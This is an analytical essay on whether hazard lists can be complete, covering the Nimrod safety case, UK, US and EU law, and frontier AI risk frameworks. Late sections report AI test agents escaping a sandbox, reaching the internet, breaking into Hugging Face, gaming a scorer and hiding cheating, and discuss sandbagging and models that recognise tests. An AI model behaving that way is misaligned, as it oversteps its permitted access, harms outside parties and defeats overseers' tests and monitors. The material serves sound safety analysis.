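The safety case listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Baber, who led the ministry's team, said afterwards that it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought a higher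 grade would have led to further action.

The review says that the safety case "missed the key dangers", even though H73 was on its list of hazards. The safety case understated how serious H73 was and also seems to have missed its most likely cause. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, and that competent work would have identified the risk from the air-to-air refuelling equipment, which BAE's predecessor had fitted permanently in about 1989. In this report's terms, the list included the hazard but apparently not the scenario that killed the crew.

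Showing that the Nimrod safety case was inadequate did not require a complete list of hazards, because the case did not support even the two weakest claims. It could not claim that the design controlled every identified hazard, because the log still had open entries. Anyone could have discovered this by reading the reports and counting the open hazards. Nor could it claim that a competent team had properly applied a recognised method, because the work was full of errors and nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part in it.

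Few people looked that closely, because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because only about half of the 30 years came after the refuelling modification and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

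### Writing down the doubts

*Assurance 2.0*, an approach developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, sets a stricter standard. They want a safety case to provide "indefeasible" assurance, which means that no known doubt could overturn its main claim. The people preparing the case look for such doubts, called *defeaters*, and try to answer each one. They record any they cannot answer as residual doubts, so that whoever authorises the system knows what they are accepting.

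Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) apply the approach in templates for safety cases of autonomous systems that use machine learning. They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a timer that is too slow for the tank's new pump. An *undercutting* defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as the fact that the analysts never spoke to the maintenance staff.

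One template for hazard analysis requires an appropriate process and qualified analysts, and also a claim that the analysis identifies "all relevant scenarios". It sensibly uses the weaker claims about process and analysts to support the stronger claim about scenarios rather than replace it. The word "relevant" still needs a definition, or people can call any omission irrelevant.

Every safety case faces the doubt that there may be a hazard nobody has thought of. No one can fully answer this doubt, so if it counts as a defeater, no safety case can pass. If a safety case may ignore it, we are back to considering only identified hazards. The best option is probably to record it as a residual doubt, together with whatever limits the damage, such as a thicker wall or regular inspections. It's unclear how much such a doubt should lower confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of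 confidence" a research topic, and say that in many situations people will judge that the doubts are no longer significant and call their confidence "adequate". At least the reader can then see which doubts they considered, and such a list would have included H73, which was open and unclassified.

### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects to safety cases partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. She prefers a prescribed process. Her mailing-list message *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014) argues that such a process isn't subject to this bias, because engineers only have to follow it and don't select what to show the regulator.

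The Nimrod safety case supports her first point, since the people who wrote it assumed its conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they agree that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

Her second point is less convincing. Engineers who follow a prescribed HAZOP still have to decide which deviations are credible and how serious they are, and they can be too optimistic about both. Haddon-Cave also found that people were producing military safety cases merely to comply with the rules, and engineers could easily follow a prescribed process for the same reason.

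Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement". A comparison between industries can't show that safety cases cause accidents, because governments may require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that Britain's 1992 offshore safety case rules followed the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people.

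Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", and to have the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. Another remedy for confirmation bias is to make it someone's job to disagree. Jones describes how Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment divides the safety work on nuclear warheads among four groups. One makes the safety case, a second challenges it, a third decides, and a fourth continually looks for flaws that the others missed.

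The Nimrod also nominally had an independent challenger, QinetiQ. Asking QinetiQ for a written argument that the aircraft was *unsafe* might have worked better than asking for a signature, because such an argument is hard to write without reading the reports.

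## What the law requires instead of completeness

A challenger can always ask for another search, but a court has to decide whether the search already done was enough. The laws discussed here mostly require people to find the hazards they could reasonably have found. Even a rule that refers to "all hazards" is narrower than its wording suggests.

### "Suitable and sufficient"

In Britain, regulation 3 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks its work poses to employees and other people, so that it can identify what it must do to comply with safety law.

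The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained these words in a code of practice, *Management of health and safety at work*. According to a summary by Notify Technology, a software company, employers should take reasonable steps to identify risks, such as reading official guidance and suppliers' manuals and looking at good practice in their industry. They should also get specialist advice on complex processes, and the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. HSE withdrew the code in Great Britain in 2013, but Northern Ireland's regulator still has it on its website.

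The owner of the pressure tank would therefore have to read the pump's manual and find out who maintains the tank, which would probably reveal the fitter. The owner would not have to commission research into new ways for steel to fail.

An assessment can also be inadequate even if it lists the hazard. *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a judgment published by The National Archives, concerned a carer who slipped on ice while walking to a client's home. Her employer knew that carers had such falls every year, and one witness called them "a dead cert". A 2005 assessment had identified the risk in general terms. But the employer had only advised carers to wear appropriate footwear, without saying what that was, and had never considered giving them attachments that grip the ice. The UK Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's finding that this breached regulation 3.

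### What an employer ought to have known

*Allison v London Underground* (2008) shows how a court decides whether an employer should have found a hazard. Ms Allison drove Underground trains, which move only while the driver presses a handle. London Underground knew that such handles could injure drivers' arms and wrists, so it had consulted an ergonomist, an expert in fitting equipment to its users. It later added a grooved end, which experienced drivers had suggested to make the handle more comfortable, without consulting an expert again. Nobody told Allison where to put her thumb. She rested it against the groove and developed tenosynovitis, an inflammation around the tendons. By January 2004, London Underground was teaching drivers to tuck their thumbs under the handle, according to Brightmine's *Employers must base training on risks they ought to foresee*.

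According to Thompsons, the law firm that represented Allison, Lady Justice Smith held in the Court of Appeal that training must deal with the risks the employer *ought* to have known about, meaning those that a suitable and sufficient assessment would have revealed. The court rejected the trial judge's view that training was adequate if it dealt with the risks the company had foreseen. It also rejected the argument by Allison's lawyers that the company was liable because its training had failed to prevent the injury, whatever anyone knew about the risk. Allison won because London Underground should have asked an ergonomist about the new handle.

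This test could easily become circular, because an assessment is sufficient if it finds what the employer ought to know, and the employer ought to know what a sufficient assessment would find. Smith avoided this by identifying a specific step that the company had skipped. Reviewers of hazard analyses could do the same. They may not be able to tell whether a list is adequate, but they can often tell that a part has changed and nobody has repeated the analysis.

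Smith also discussed an earlier case, *Dugmore v Swansea NHS Trust* (2002), in which an employee developed an allergy to latex. Foreign publications had warned of this risk, but nobody in the UK had published anything about it. The court held that the employer could have discovered the risk and provided vinyl gloves. In Aven's terms, the risk was an unknown known, and the employer was legally expected to look for it in foreign publications.

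### The inflatable pool

*Uren v Corporate Leisure* (2011) arose from a "health and fun day" for members of the Royal Air Force, where competitors collected plastic fruit from an inflatable pool that contained 18 inches of water. In the first heat, some competitors dived in head first. Law Gazette reports that a Ministry of Defence photographer filmed that heat and told another spectator that someone would get hurt. Mr Uren later dived in the same way, and Legal Island's *Uren v Corporate Leisure (UK) Ltd & Anor [2013] EWHC 353* records that he was paralysed for life.

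The first trial judge dismissed the claim. According to the summary in *Uren v Corporate Leisure (UK) Ltd and Others*, he weighed a small risk against the benefits of the game. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, partly because the judge had not properly explained why he preferred the defendants' expert. Smith, who also heard this appeal, accepted that a bad risk assessment never injures anyone directly. But an employer is liable if a proper assessment would probably have led to a precaution that would probably have prevented the injury. At the retrial in 2013, the judge found that the RAF and the pool's supplier should both have foreseen the risk and banned diving.

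Under Smith's test, an omission matters only if correcting it would have changed what people did. The same test would be useful for any hazard analysis. Adding "the operator restarts the pump" to the tank's list achieves little if the designers would have built the same tank anyway, but adding the fitter would probably lead them to put a lock on the pump's switch.

Smith also warned that a form that scores each risk can lead people to focus on showing compliance instead of identifying danger. The RAF and the supplier had not discussed risk assessment with each other.

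The Law Society of Scotland's *Court sets out place of health and safety duties* explains that, because of an Act of 2013, employees can no longer claim damages simply for a breach of these statutory duties. They have to prove negligence, but courts still use the duties to help decide what a careful employer would have done.

### Foreseeing the danger, not the accident

Employers can also face prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, even if nobody has been hurt. *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) concerned a worker who died after getting trapped in what New Law Journal (2011) describes as jelly-bean machinery. The parties disputed whether he had put himself in danger and whether the company could have foreseen that he would. The Court of Appeal heard the case together with one against the waste company Veolia. A Veolia worker was picking litter on foot beside a dual carriageway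 while a colleague drove a van slowly behind him. A lorry hit the van, which shot forward and killed the man on foot. Veolia blamed the death on bad driving.

The court dismissed both appeals. Veal, one of the solicitors who acted in the cases, explains the reasoning in *Controlled risks*. The Act is concerned with exposure to risk, and an accident is only evidence that the risk existed. The companies had to foresee that moving machinery can trap people and that traffic can hit someone working beside a road, but not why this worker would be inside the machine or why this lorry would fail to stop. *Sweet tangerine* (Solicitors Journal, 2011) discusses an earlier case, *R v Chargot* (2008), in which the company was guilty even though nobody had seen how a dumper truck driver died.

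In hazard analysis terms, the courts expect employers to identify hazards but not to list every scenario. This is reasonable, because a machine guard protects people whatever their reason for reaching in. But a prosecutor can make almost any accident look foreseeable by describing it broadly enough. The court kept some limit by allowing a jury to consider foreseeability when it decides whether there was a material risk, and Lord Justice Hughes doubted that anyone could take practicable steps against an unforeseeable danger. He added that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

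### A duty to find all major accident hazards

The rules for offshore oil and gas installations come closest to requiring completeness. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended a safety case for every installation, and regulation 16 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the safety case to demonstrate that "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident have been ...".

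The requirement covers only major accidents. HSE's *Selection criteria for investigation* quotes the definition, which includes fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and releases of dangerous substances that kill or seriously injure people, or could easily do so. An operator can leave out hazards such as a wet staircase. When the government revised the definition for the 2015 rules, it removed helicopter collisions and added major environmental incidents, so operators needed a different list even if nothing on their platforms had changed.

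Regulation 16 also requires details only "to the extent that it is reasonable to expect" them when the operator submits the safety case. If scientists discover a new hazard two years later, that does not show that the operator broke the rule.

The regulator's own guidance limits the duty further, to major accident hazards that are "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that does not appear in regulation 16. Under HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, assessors look for a systematic process that identifies all such hazards. They also expect operators to consider every significant foreseeable activity, describe accidents that might affect only a few people, and normally consult the workforce. APOSC dates from 2006 and was written for an earlier version of the rules, but that version had the same requirement, and HSE still lists the document among its guidance.

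HSE has no complete list of hazards to compare with the operator's, so it can assess only whether the method was sound and whether the operator's list omits anything a competent person would expect to see. In practice, the offshore duty therefore resembles the ordinary duty to make a sufficient assessment. But an offshore operator has to convince the regulator before the installation starts work, so an assessor who notices a missing hazard can still prevent an accident. Many other employers have to defend their assessments only after someone has been hurt.

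However, an operator who has to demonstrate that "all hazards" have been identified will be tempted to write exactly that in the safety case, even though the evidence supports only the claim that a systematic search found all the foreseeable ones.

### American process safety and "recognized hazards"

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a special rule for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The employer must carry out a *process hazard analysis* to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards involved in the process". The rule doesn't define how complete the analysis must be. Instead, it specifies much of the work:

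- The team uses HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree, a checklist, "what if" questions or an equivalent method.
- At least one member has experience of the particular process.
- The analysis covers human factors, the layout of the site and previous incidents that could have been catastrophic.
- The employer updates the analysis at least every five years.

Inspectors can check each of these fairly easily, and the update deals with lists going out of date. But as Taylor's early HAZOP showed, a team can use a recognised method and still miss most of the hazards.

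Where no specific standard applies, American employers have a general duty to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A hazard is recognised if the employer or its industry knows about it. This seems narrower than the duty in *Allison*, which covers hazards that an employer would have discovered by investigating. For example, if only a few foreign researchers had written about latex allergies, an American hospital could have argued that its industry did not yet recognise the hazard.

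Under the American test, an employer's own hazard analysis can also be used as evidence against it. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer. The evidence that SeaWorld had recognised the danger included its own safety procedures and incident reports. An employer might conclude that it is safer not to write hazards down. The industry's knowledge counts too, so an employer's ignorance is not a complete defence. But the test gives employers little reason to search for hazards that are new to the whole industry.

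### Known and foreseeable risks under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and keep updating the assessment with information from the system's actual use.

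Article 9 of the Act sets out these duties but limits them to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, since a software company can't retrain all the recruiters who use its product. But a serious risk that nobody can reduce in these ways might be the best reason not to release a system, and an assessment that considers only fixable risks could omit it.

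Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", its provider must assess and mitigate them. These duties and the rules for high-risk systems take effect on different dates, partly because the EU has postponed the latter. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

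| What the duties cover | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way for providers of these models to comply. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security sets out the search for systemic risks in steps:

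1. Compile a list of risks that could come from the model, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider uses information about the model, about similar models and from outside sources.
2. Analyse the nature and possible sources of each risk, such as what the model can do and how people might use it.
3. Decide from this analysis which of the risks are systemic.
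4. Add four risks that every signatory must consider. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
5. Develop scenarios that show how each identified risk could lead to harm.

Because four risks are compulsory, a provider can't overlook the dangers that experts already worry about most. The open search in the first three steps is meant to find others, but the Code doesn't specify how much searching is enough. If a provider finds only the four compulsory risks, a reader can't tell from the length of its list whether it searched well.

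### Defects that nobody could have discovered

EU product liability law, which decides who pays after an accident, deals directly with hazards that were unknown to everyone. Under a 1985 directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it was not negligent. But it can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risks defence*, and member states may exclude it.

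The defence is hard to use. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, whatever the manufacturer or its industry knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find that article. Accessibility is therefore a matter of degree, and search engines and machine translation have presumably made much more knowledge accessible since 1997.

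A directive adopted in 2024 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have put it into national law. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI. It keeps the development risks defence, but a manufacturer that still controls a product after release, for instance by sending it updates, must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect during that period of control. A software company may therefore be liable for a hazard that was undiscoverable at launch but that researchers described a year later.

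Manufacturers who rely on this defence have to prove that no accessible source would have revealed the defect. This is easier than proving a hazard list complete, because the defect is known by the time of the trial. Historians of the technology can then search the literature for it, which nobody could have done before someone had thought of it.

### Blameless accidents

A legal standard can't simply replace a completeness claim in a safety case, because it was designed to answer a different question. In *Blair-Ford v CRS Adventures* (2012), another judgment published by The National Archives, a teacher suffered a catastrophic injury at an activity centre, during a contest where people threw a wellington boot backwards between their legs. His lawyers argued that a proper assessment would have led the centre to change the method of throwing. The centre replied that it had assessed its activities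 reasonably, beforehand and on the day, and that nobody could have foreseen such an injury. The court rejected the teacher's claim.

So the centre was not to blame, but the throw was as dangerous as before the judgment. If the centre had repeated the contest a week after the accident with the same written assessment, that assessment might no longer have been sufficient, because everyone now knew about the risk.

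Conversely, an employer who never assesses a harmless activity may be breaking the law without putting anyone in danger. Whether an employer has complied is therefore only indirect evidence of how dangerous the work is.

Judges also have to decide what was foreseeable when they already know what happened. In *Uren*, the photographer's remark is particularly useful evidence because he made it before the injury. Engineers can create similar evidence by dating their hazard lists and recording why they dismissed any hazard, although a prosecutor could use those records too.

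Legal compliance supports the limited claim that competent people looked for hazards where others in their position would have looked. The value of that claim depends on how well the technology is understood. Foreseeable hazards probably account for nearly all the risk from a passenger lift, but they may account for much less of the risk from a new kind of machine. A court setting a fine can take into account that nobody could reasonably have anticipated an explosion as violent as the one at Buncefield, but a planner also has to allow for explosions for which nobody would be to blame.

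## Whether general-purpose AI differs in kind or in degree

A duty to find foreseeable hazards covers less of the risk when a technology is new, and general-purpose AI is very new. Some researchers think nobody can list its hazards the way engineers list those of a reactor or an aircraft. Others think the established methods would work and AI developers have hardly tried them. The developers' own policies describe only a limited search for hazards, which supports the second group on at least one point.

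### How AI developers look for risks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in a field this young.

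Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, chosen mostly from the four that the EU's Code of Practice makes compulsory. The companies did worst at committing to look for risks that nobody has named yet. Every framework scored between 0% and 10% on this, where 10% means that it barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

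These scores rate documents, and a company may search harder than its document promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues credited only what was in the then-current frameworks. Some of those frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

The companies seldom explain why they leave a risk out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including one, which require among other things that the risk be plausible, severe and measurable. Measurability is a reasonable requirement for tracking risks, but it tends to exclude new hazards, because nobody has a measure for a hazard before someone has thought of it. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models because it considers the studies of their likelihood too immature. Immature studies leave the size of these risks uncertain,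 which doesn't justify treating them as small.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do. They give less coverage to its *affordances* (such as the tools and connections it gets) and to the setting in which people use it. Public catalogues of AI risks reduce developers' blind spots but may give a misleading impression of completeness. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted attention.

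A more systematic search would probably make developers' lists more complete. Researchers who applied STPA to AI have found that it can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The lists are therefore incomplete at least partly because of the effort and method that went into them, as Garrick argued about nuclear risk studies.

### The completeness premise in AI safety cases

A safety case for an AI model needs the same extra premise as one for a pressure tank, but the premise can be hard to spot. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments into types. One type runs like this:

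1. The system follows the company's safety framework.
2. "No system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks."
3. Therefore the system poses no unacceptable risk.

The second premise includes the claim that the framework is complete. If the framework omits a serious risk, a company can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. None of the twelve frameworks commits its company to a process for finding new kinds of risk, so this premise currently has little support.

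Another type of argument compares a new model with an older one and concludes that it is no more dangerous. The older model's record covers even hazards that nobody has named, but developers compare the models using tests designed around hazards they already know about, so the argument still depends on a list. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If a company accepts each new model that is at most 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten models could be about 2.6 times the original.

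A third type of claim is that a model cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it. No one can test every possible modification and use, so tests that find no such harm can support this claim but not prove it.

Some papers state explicitly that they assume completeness. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) does so for models that might secretly pursue goals of their own, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does so for cyberattacks. Readers can then ask what supports the assumption, which is harder when it is hidden in a phrase such as "follows our framework".

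### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The incident is a good test case because OpenAI published a list of risks beforehand and a detailed account afterwards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Instead, the agents turned an internal service that supplied software packages into a message board, and they used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach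 the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI describes the attack as a form of cheating in which agents looked for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The two accounts partly agree, since OpenAI also reports that most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would require more. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not require more, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

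People at OpenAI had listed or noticed almost every element before July:

| Element | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|
| A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software | ExploitGym existed to measure this |
| A model undermines the safeguards around it | OpenAI's safety framework tracked this as a category of risk |
| A model makes uncontrolled connections to the internet | OpenAI had designed the sandbox's network controls to prevent this |
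| A model cheats to earn a higher score | OpenAI had published research on this a decade earlier |
| Agents leave messages for one another without permission | An OpenAI team saw this in late May |
| Agents with impossible tasks persist for a long time and draw each other away from those tasks | OpenAI's reports describe this combination as unexpected |

The events in the last row were probably not rare, although OpenAI's technical report calls them "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". More than a fifth of the test's tasks (198 of 898) appeared impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had also reached the internet without permission in May and taken over the package service in June. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a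 new message board and internet access again.

The people in charge did not expect the breach, but others had foreseen much of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who dealt with the damage in early July did not know how much the messages mattered. Much of the hazard was thus an unknown known, like the misleading water level that engineers had described before the Three Mile Island accident.

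Neither OpenAI report describes an earlier analysis of how agents in separate tests might pool their discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues had pointed out in April that most assessments examined models in isolation and that tests with several agents were still underdeveloped. A broad entry such as "a model gets out of its sandbox" would have covered the break-in, but nobody would have known from it to watch the package service.

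### What would count as a difference in kind

The incident resembles older accidents in many ways, so it helps to decide in advance what would make AI different in kind. For a mature technology, engineers can sometimes justify a claim such as "our search would very probably have found any hazard likely to kill ten people". General-purpose AI would differ in kind if nobody could justify this claim for it, however much time and money they spent. It would differ in degree if people could justify the claim with more work, for a narrower use or for a shorter time.

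Researchers have proposed at least six features that might make general-purpose AI different in kind. Each has a counterpart in another field, and if people in that field can justify useful claims despite the feature, that feature alone isn't enough to make AI different in kind. This comparison is limited because features that people can manage separately may be unmanageable together.

### No fixed function

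Hazard analysis normally starts from what a system is for. A tank holds fluid, so a HAZOP team can ask what happens if it holds more fluid than intended, or the wrong fluid. A general-purpose model can write software, discuss symptoms and explain chemistry, so the team has no single intended use from which to define deviations.

Computers have no fixed function either, so engineers analyse a computer in a particular job, such as controlling a pump. Suppliers of car parts often don't know which car a part will end up in, so the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets them state assumptions about its use, which the carmaker then checks. A firm that uses an AI model can limit its claim in the same way. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. An analyst could search that system for hazards almost as thoroughly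 as other office software.

A developer that sells a model to everyone can't narrow its completeness claim to one use. Computer makers can't either, so they don't claim that a computer is safe whatever people do with it. AI developers need a stronger claim, partly because misusing an ordinary computer usually requires writing or obtaining a suitable program, while misusing a model may only require asking. More people can therefore do more kinds of harm, which makes the list of hazards longer and its gaps more dangerous. This is a large difference of degree for developers, and a much smaller one for a firm that uses a model for one job.

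### Behaviour that nobody can take apart

FMEA and fault trees depend on dividing a system into parts whose functions the analyst understands. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can explain some of what goes on inside the model, but an analyst can't list what happens if each number is wrong.

Doctors have worked with a similar gap since the 1840s, using general anaesthetics without a full explanation of how they cause unconsciousness. Regulators rely on trials instead. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, regulators can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients.

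AI developers can run far larger trials. To show with the same confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 10 million requests, they would need about 30 million answers, none of them dangerous. A computer can produce that many, but a person or program has to judge them. A model that met this standard and received a billion requests a day could still give up to 100 dangerous answers daily.

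Patients who later take a drug mostly resemble those in its trial, and few of them try thousands of variations on a dose to find one that does harm. Some users of AI models do vary their requests this way to get harmful output, and Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in wording can alter a test's results considerably. A similar trial of an AI model can therefore support a claim about ordinary use much better than one about deliberate misuse.

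A drug trial also doesn't produce a complete list of side effects, since doctors may fail to notice one or to connect it with the drug. Regulators approve drugs anyway and keep collecting reports. So people can justify claims about systems they can't take apart, but these claims are about how often known kinds of harm occur.

### Open surroundings and open actions

No one can list everything that a general-purpose model or a self-driving car might encounter. The car's engineers limit the problem by specifying where and when it may drive itself, for example only on certain streets and in good weather. Outside these conditions, it hands control to a person or stops. Lee and colleagues describe the equivalent claim for AI, that a system is safe within tested limits and halts or calls a human when it leaves them.

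This works only if the system can recognise the limits and has a safe way to stop. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a company's accounts may leave them in a mess, much as a car that stops on a motorway may be in danger.

Cars are also easier to analyze because they can do only a few things. Even on a strange road, a car can only steer, brake or accelerate, so an STPA team can go through its commands in a table like the one for the pressure tank. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no such short list. Developers can restrict it to approved tools, but the Hugging Face incident showed that this may achieve little, because an approved package service was used as a message board, which nobody had approved.

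The wide range of actions open to an agent may be a bigger problem for hazard analysis than the wide range of surroundings it can encounter, but this too is a matter of degree. Office workers can also use equipment in ways nobody intended. A developer can narrow an agent's range of actions by removing tools, but this makes the agent less useful.

### Capabilities discovered after training

Engineers decide what a pump should do before they build it, while developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Lee and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons AI doesn't fit the older kind of safety case.

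Chemists are in a similar position with a new compound. They can predict some of its properties from its structure but have to test for others, and they may not think of the right test. Manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were not very toxic and did not burn. More than 40 years later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Even careful tests for toxicity and flammability would not have revealed this.

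A compound's molecules stay the same after a test, but developers may train a model further after testing it. What a model can do also depends on the tools, instructions and computing time it gets, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give it less of these than later users will. A test result for a model is therefore more like a result for a compound in one particular mixture than for the compound alone.

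Chemists handle an unknown compound in small quantities and behind a shield because the test itself may be dangerous. OpenAI used a sandbox for the same reason, but it applied fewer safeguards in its ExploitGym tests than to its released models. It later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Developers who discover hazards by testing need to analyze the hazards of the tests first.

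### A system that may recognise its tests

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, whereas inspecting a tank does not change the strength of its wall. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model could hide dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Machines have behaved differently under test before. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so an investigator could look for it and ask who had ordered it. An AI model could develop such behaviour during training without anyone intending it.

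This weakens the evidence from a clean test. In the earlier example, a search that would find a missing hazard nine times out of ten came back clean, which reduced the chance that one existed from 50% to about 9%. Suppose instead that the hazard is a dangerous tendency in a model, that half of the models with this tendency would recognise every test and conceal the tendency, and that a test would detect it in the other half nine times out of ten. One clean test then reduces the chance from 50% only to about 35%. Further tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 33%, because the models that conceal the tendency pass them all.

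OpenAI's agents often reasoned about how the scorer worked, and some tried to hide their cheating from it. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts at concealment it observed altered the records that its graders and monitors used. This is less worrying than successful concealment, but an investigation is more likely to find attempts that failed.

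The nearest counterpart is a human attacker, who can also study the defences and wait. Security engineers respond by assuming breach. Some AI safety cases similarly accept that the model may be able and inclined to do serious harm, and argue that the controls around it would prevent this. That argument depends on premises about the controls. A typical one in Lee and colleagues' examples is that a system without access to outside networks can't send out sensitive data. This is true by definition, but OpenAI's sandbox shows that people can be wrong about whether the system has access.

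Developers also have advantages over someone guarding against a spy. They can copy a model, give it the same test thousands of times and read much of its written reasoning. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system after the incident, using the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so this is weak evidence that the system would catch unexpected behaviour in future.

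Of the six features, this one comes closest to a difference in kind from mature *safety* engineering, because it weakens the grounds for concluding that a system is sound when an inspection finds no faults. The difference from security engineering is smaller, since security engineers have long had to work without being able to draw that conclusion.

### A list that goes out of date

Even a good list of hazards goes out of date. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification, with AI systems that change through further training, new data and new tools. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be told when the model changes.

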